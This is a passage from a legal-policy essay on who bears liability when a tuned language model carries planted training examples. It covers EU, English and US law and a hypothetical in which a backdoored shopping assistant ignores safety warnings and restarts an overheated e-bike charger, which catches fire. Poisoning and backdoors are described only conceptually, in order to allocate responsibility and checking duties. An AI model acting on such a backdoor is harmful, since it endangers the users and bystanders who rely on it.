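Fine-tuning may count as a substantial modification. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a change must meet two conditions to qualify. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the risk. Larkfield's tuning on 12,000 examples could meet that test, even though it used far too little computing power to make Larkfield the model's provider under the AI Act.

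A firm that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part it didn't affect. This defence works for a bicycle with new brakes, but it is harder to apply to a tuned model, which Hopkins and colleagues compare to a blended soup because nobody can separate the ingredients. Larkfield could show that the original model has the same fault, but a court would still have to decide whether the fault relates to a "part" that Larkfield didn't affect.

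The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading a model to an open repository isn't commercial in itself, so a volunteer or a university would normally be exempt, but a developer that charges for its model is not. The Directive probably also covers a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid service, because commercial supply can be free of charge. It is debatable whether a model counts as open-source software if its developer publishes the weights but not the code or data behind them.

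### A fire after a long conversation

Suppose a German retailer sells electric bicycles with an app under its own name. An assistant in the app answers questions and can restart a charger that has switched itself off. Larkfield built the assistant in 2027 on an open-weight model from a commercial developer outside the EU. The developer's tuning data contained planted examples that taught the model to ignore safety warnings in long conversations. A customer, Marta, spends an hour asking about her order, and the assistant then restarts an overheated charger, which catches fire.

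| Marta's loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| A burned hand and lost earnings | Yes | Negligence or contract |
| Furniture worth €8,000 | Yes | Negligence or contract |
| A laptop she used only for work | No | Negligence or contract |
| A €300 refund the assistant wrongly refused | No | Contract with the retailer |
| Her address, which the assistant sent to an outsider | No | Data protection law |

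The Directive excludes purely financial loss and breaches of privacy, which resemble the harm that most realistic attacks on support assistants would cause. It therefore offers little protection in ordinary customer service. It matters more when a model controls equipment or helps with medical treatment.

For the losses it covers, Marta can sue the retailer, whose name is on the app, as well as Larkfield and the base-model developer. She must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but she doesn't have to find the planted examples. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and restarting an overheated charger may well count as such a malfunction. They must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult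 to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendants can try to rebut these presumptions.

Once Marta has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as Larkfield's logs and data record. If a defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from suppliers that aren't party to the case. Those suppliers can withhold trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if they refuse to disclose. Marta would therefore have a better chance of seeing evidence about the base model's training data if she sued its developer.

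To win against the developer, she has to show that the base model was defective and made the assistant defective. An expert could test this by holding the same long conversation with the original open-weight model. If that model also ignored warnings, the developer might still blame the assistant's design, because Larkfield let a language model control a charger without an independent safety cut-off. A component maker isn't liable for a defect due to the design of the finished product.

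The defendants can't reduce what they owe Marta by blaming whoever planted the examples. They can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't enough to discover the defect. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the firm itself knew. The defence should fail if a competent reader of the data would have recognised the planted examples, but it might succeed for a backdoor that no known method could find. Larkfield would presumably argue that it never had the data, but the wording of the test offers little support for that argument, because the test concerns what could be discovered with existing knowledge rather than which files one company held.

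The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

If the assistant had only told Marta that it was safe to restart the charger, the defendants could also argue that its answer was information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that wrong health advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Marta would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the answer. Her argument seems stronger because the new Directive expressly treats AI systems as products, but the courts will have to settle the point.

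Suppose the court awards Marta €20,000. Each liable firm owes her the whole sum, so she can collect it from whichever is easiest to reach. That firm can then seek a contribution from the others under national law. The base model's licence can't limit what its developer owes Marta, because the Directive overrides such terms. If a university had published the model non-commercially, the Directive would give Larkfield no claim against the university, and the commercial firms would bear the loss.

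### Differences between national laws

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries were late. Reed Smith counted only three that had finished by late summer 2026: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany published its law in October. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Claims for other losses depend mostly on national rules about fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing the proposed rules back.

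Italy has already acted on its own. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer.

In Britain, strict product liability still rests on a 1987 Act, and it is unclear how far that Act covers software. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed extending strict liability to software and AI systems. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the consultation is open until 14 January 2027 and that the final report is due late that year. Northern Ireland has to implement the EU Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. For now, a customer in England would rely mainly on negligence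 and contract.

### Negligence and contract in England and the United States

In both countries, a negligence claim requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The hard question is which checks on training data count as reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, by which a firm is careless if it omits a precaution and

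B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. English judges weigh similar factors without a formula.

In the earlier example, replacing a weak audit with a strong check saved a retailer $3,000 on average if 1% of models were compromised, so the retailer needn't spend more than that. A developer whose model serves 500 such retailers should count all their losses:

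500 × $3,000 = $1.5 million.

Reading all 52,000 examples in a tuning set the size of Alpaca's would cost about $69,000. If reading them worked as well as the strong check, a developer that refused to pay would look careless, even if only 0.1% of models were compromised, because reading would save an expected $150,000. At 0.01%, the expected saving falls to $15,000 and refusing becomes reasonable. The court's answer would therefore depend on how likely a model is to be compromised, which nobody knows.

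Defendants will also claim that they couldn't foresee the fault. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that a person's responsibility for a failed machine depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. But the test in English law is generally whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, rather than exactly how it would happen. A developer that has read the research on 250 poisoned documents can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee poisoning, even if it couldn't have guessed the trigger. The English law firm Penningtons already warns in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* that companies with inadequate controls on their tuning data risk negligence claims.

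Negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss in either country, unless the defendant took on a special responsibility towards the claimant. If a backdoor made a retailer's assistant pay out false refunds, the retailer would struggle to recover the money from a base-model developer it had never dealt with.

Contract law covers financial loss, but usually only between the parties to the contract. Marta could sue the retailer, the retailer could sue Larkfield, and Larkfield could try to sue the developer. Claims further up the chain often fail because of exclusion clauses. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in a business's standard terms have to be reasonable. American law generally gives businesses more freedom to agree that a product comes "as is".

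The customer has an easier claim against the deployer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind English or American courts, but it shows that a customer can win without knowing who made the model or how they trained it.

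### What suppliers promise about their data

In their 2025 standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic did not promise that their training data was free of planted or mislabelled examples. OpenAI promised that its service would broadly match its documentation, but otherwise both companies supplied their services largely "as is". Both agreed to defend customers against claims that the service, or the data used to train it, infringed intellectual property such as copyrights or patents. That protection did not cover a leak of customer records or an assistant that gives dangerous advice.

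Both companies also capped most claims at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A retailer that paid $2,000 a month could recover at most about $24,000 of a $500,000 loss. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

Downloaded models usually come with less protection. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek's R1 uses the MIT licence. Under both licences, the developer supplies the model "as is", without warranty or indemnity, and excludes its own liability. Apache 2.0 lets anyone who redistributes the model sell their own warranty, at their own risk. Larkfield could therefore promise its customers that the model is sound, but it would have no such promise from the developer.

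Penningtons advises buyers to ask for warranties of data integrity, rights to audit, deadlines for reporting incidents and an explicit allocation of liability. A bank may get such terms, but a small retailer that accepts a provider's conditions online won't. A warranty also doesn't prove that anybody checked the data, because a supplier may decide that accepting the risk is cheaper than checking. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the warranty is worth little.

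### Make the base-model developer check

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a base model's tuning data, that is usually the developer, who has the examples and can check them once on behalf of every downstream service. If 500 retailers shared the $69,000 cost of reading the 52,000 examples, each would pay $138.

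Developers can object that they don't know how customers will use their models. Reed and colleagues agree that a developer can document known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. This is a good reason not to hold developers responsible for whether their data suits every use, but a weaker reason to excuse them from looking for tampering, because a training example that teaches a model to send addresses to an unfamiliar server is suspicious in any service.

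Another objection is that the developer suffers little of the harm and so has little reason to check carefully. Product liability partly answers this, because injured customers can claim compensation from a commercial developer regardless of its licence terms. It doesn't help with leaked data or slanted advice, for which the developer's terms usually leave the loss with somebody else. A legal duty to screen tuning data would be most useful for those harms.

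A developer that planted a fault in the training data would be checking its own work if it also verified the data. Only an outsider with access to the data can provide an independent check.

### Make the deployer answer for what it uses

Regulators already tend to hold the deployer responsible. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. Reed and colleagues report that the authority blamed a poorly understood model and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

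The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it chose the model, profits from it, knows how it will be used and decides what it may do. The deployer is also the party an injured customer can find. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) that regulation should focus on high-risk applications rather than on the pretrained model, though they accepted that some rules against discrimination could apply to developers.

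Reed and colleagues reply that this makes deployers liable for risks they can neither understand nor control. They are right about the training data, and most black-box audits are little help because they seldom find a fault the auditor hasn't guessed. But deployers do have some control over the harm. Marta's retailer couldn't see the planted examples, but it could have refused to let a language model restart chargers.

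Reed and colleagues also describe a perverse incentive for firms to monitor their systems less carefully. Careful monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a fault, while a firm that hardly looks can plead ignorance. No-fault liability removes most of the advantage of not looking, because ignorance is then no defence. Laws that punish only known faults could also protect firms that promptly report what they find.

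Deployers could get the information they need by contract, but Reed and colleagues doubt that they will, because suppliers want confidentiality and buyers may not know what to ask for. British financial regulation requires firms that outsource services to make sure that suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. As a result, suppliers began to offer special terms for financial firms. A similar rule could require deployers to obtain a data record. However, banks are valuable customers, and a distant model developer might stop serving small retailers that asked for one.

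### Have a host or an independent auditor check once for many

The independent evaluator that Hausenloy and colleagues propose could check a developer's data once on behalf of all its customers and recognise a slant the developer introduced on purpose.

Britain has a scheme for overseeing a supplier on behalf of a whole industry. Its Treasury can designate a firm as a "critical third party" if a failure in the firm's services could threaten the financial system. A designated firm must submit yearly self-assessments, test its response to failures and undergo an annual review. Reed and colleagues expect the major model developers to become candidates for designation. The scheme covers only finance, and it is designed to keep services running, so regulators would have to add training data to it.

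They also doubt that regulators have enough expertise to analyse what they receive, and suggest that perhaps only the large AI companies do. Asking those companies to do the analysis would again leave firms checking themselves. A better answer is to let independent specialists work with the developer's tools and data, and to charge the developer for their time. An auditor that makes a mistake could mislead every customer at once, so widely used models should have a second auditor that uses a different method.

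A hub such as Hugging Face is badly placed to check training data because it doesn't have the data for many of the models it stores. It can verify signatures, record which model a new one was built from if the publisher states it, and warn users about a faulty version. These tasks take little effort and help everyone, but they don't show that the data was sound.

### Divide the duties

Reed and colleagues favour sharing responsibility. They draw on a 2023 paper by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, which describes AI supply chains as interdependent organisations connected by flows of data and says that accountability becomes fragmented among them. Harm can come from choices that were each reasonable on their own. In Marta's case, the developer trusted its contractor, Larkfield trusted the developer, and the retailer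 trusted Larkfield to decide what the assistant could control.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The deployer would remain mainly answerable to the regulator, but its suppliers would have duties too.

When parties share duties, each may assume another has done the work. Giving each party a specific check, based on what it can see, reduces this risk. The holder of the tuning data would screen it and sign the record, the firm that tunes the model would do the same for its own examples, and the deployer would test and restrict the finished service. Joint liability would then protect the customer, who could claim from any liable firm and leave the firms to settle their shares. To protect customers against more than physical injuries, lawmakers would have to extend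 this liability to leaked data and at least some financial losses.

This division is suitable because those who can inspect the data seldom suffer the harm. It requires the holders of the data to inspect it and to pay part of the loss if they don't. None of the other positions includes both requirements, although a strict duty on commercial developers comes close.

Small open-source developers still need different treatment. A volunteer who tunes a model on 5,000 examples can list the sources and publish a hash in an afternoon, but can't pay for an outside audit or a €20,000 claim. The European Parliament and Council partly recognised this in the Directive, which exempts non-commercial software and lets a small software firm supply a component under an agreement that the manufacturer using it won't claim the money back from the firm. The injured person's rights stay the same, and the larger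 firm bears the loss.

Exempting free models has a serious drawback, because publishing a tampered model is the most credible way to attack a small deployer. But strict liability would do little to stop an attacker who publishes under a false name, and it could drive honest volunteers away. Criminal law and ordinary claims for deliberate harm still apply to attackers who can be identified. The duty to check should instead fall on the first company that builds the free model into something it sells. That company can pay for the checks with the money it saved on the model, and it can choose another model if it can't get enough evidence about the data.
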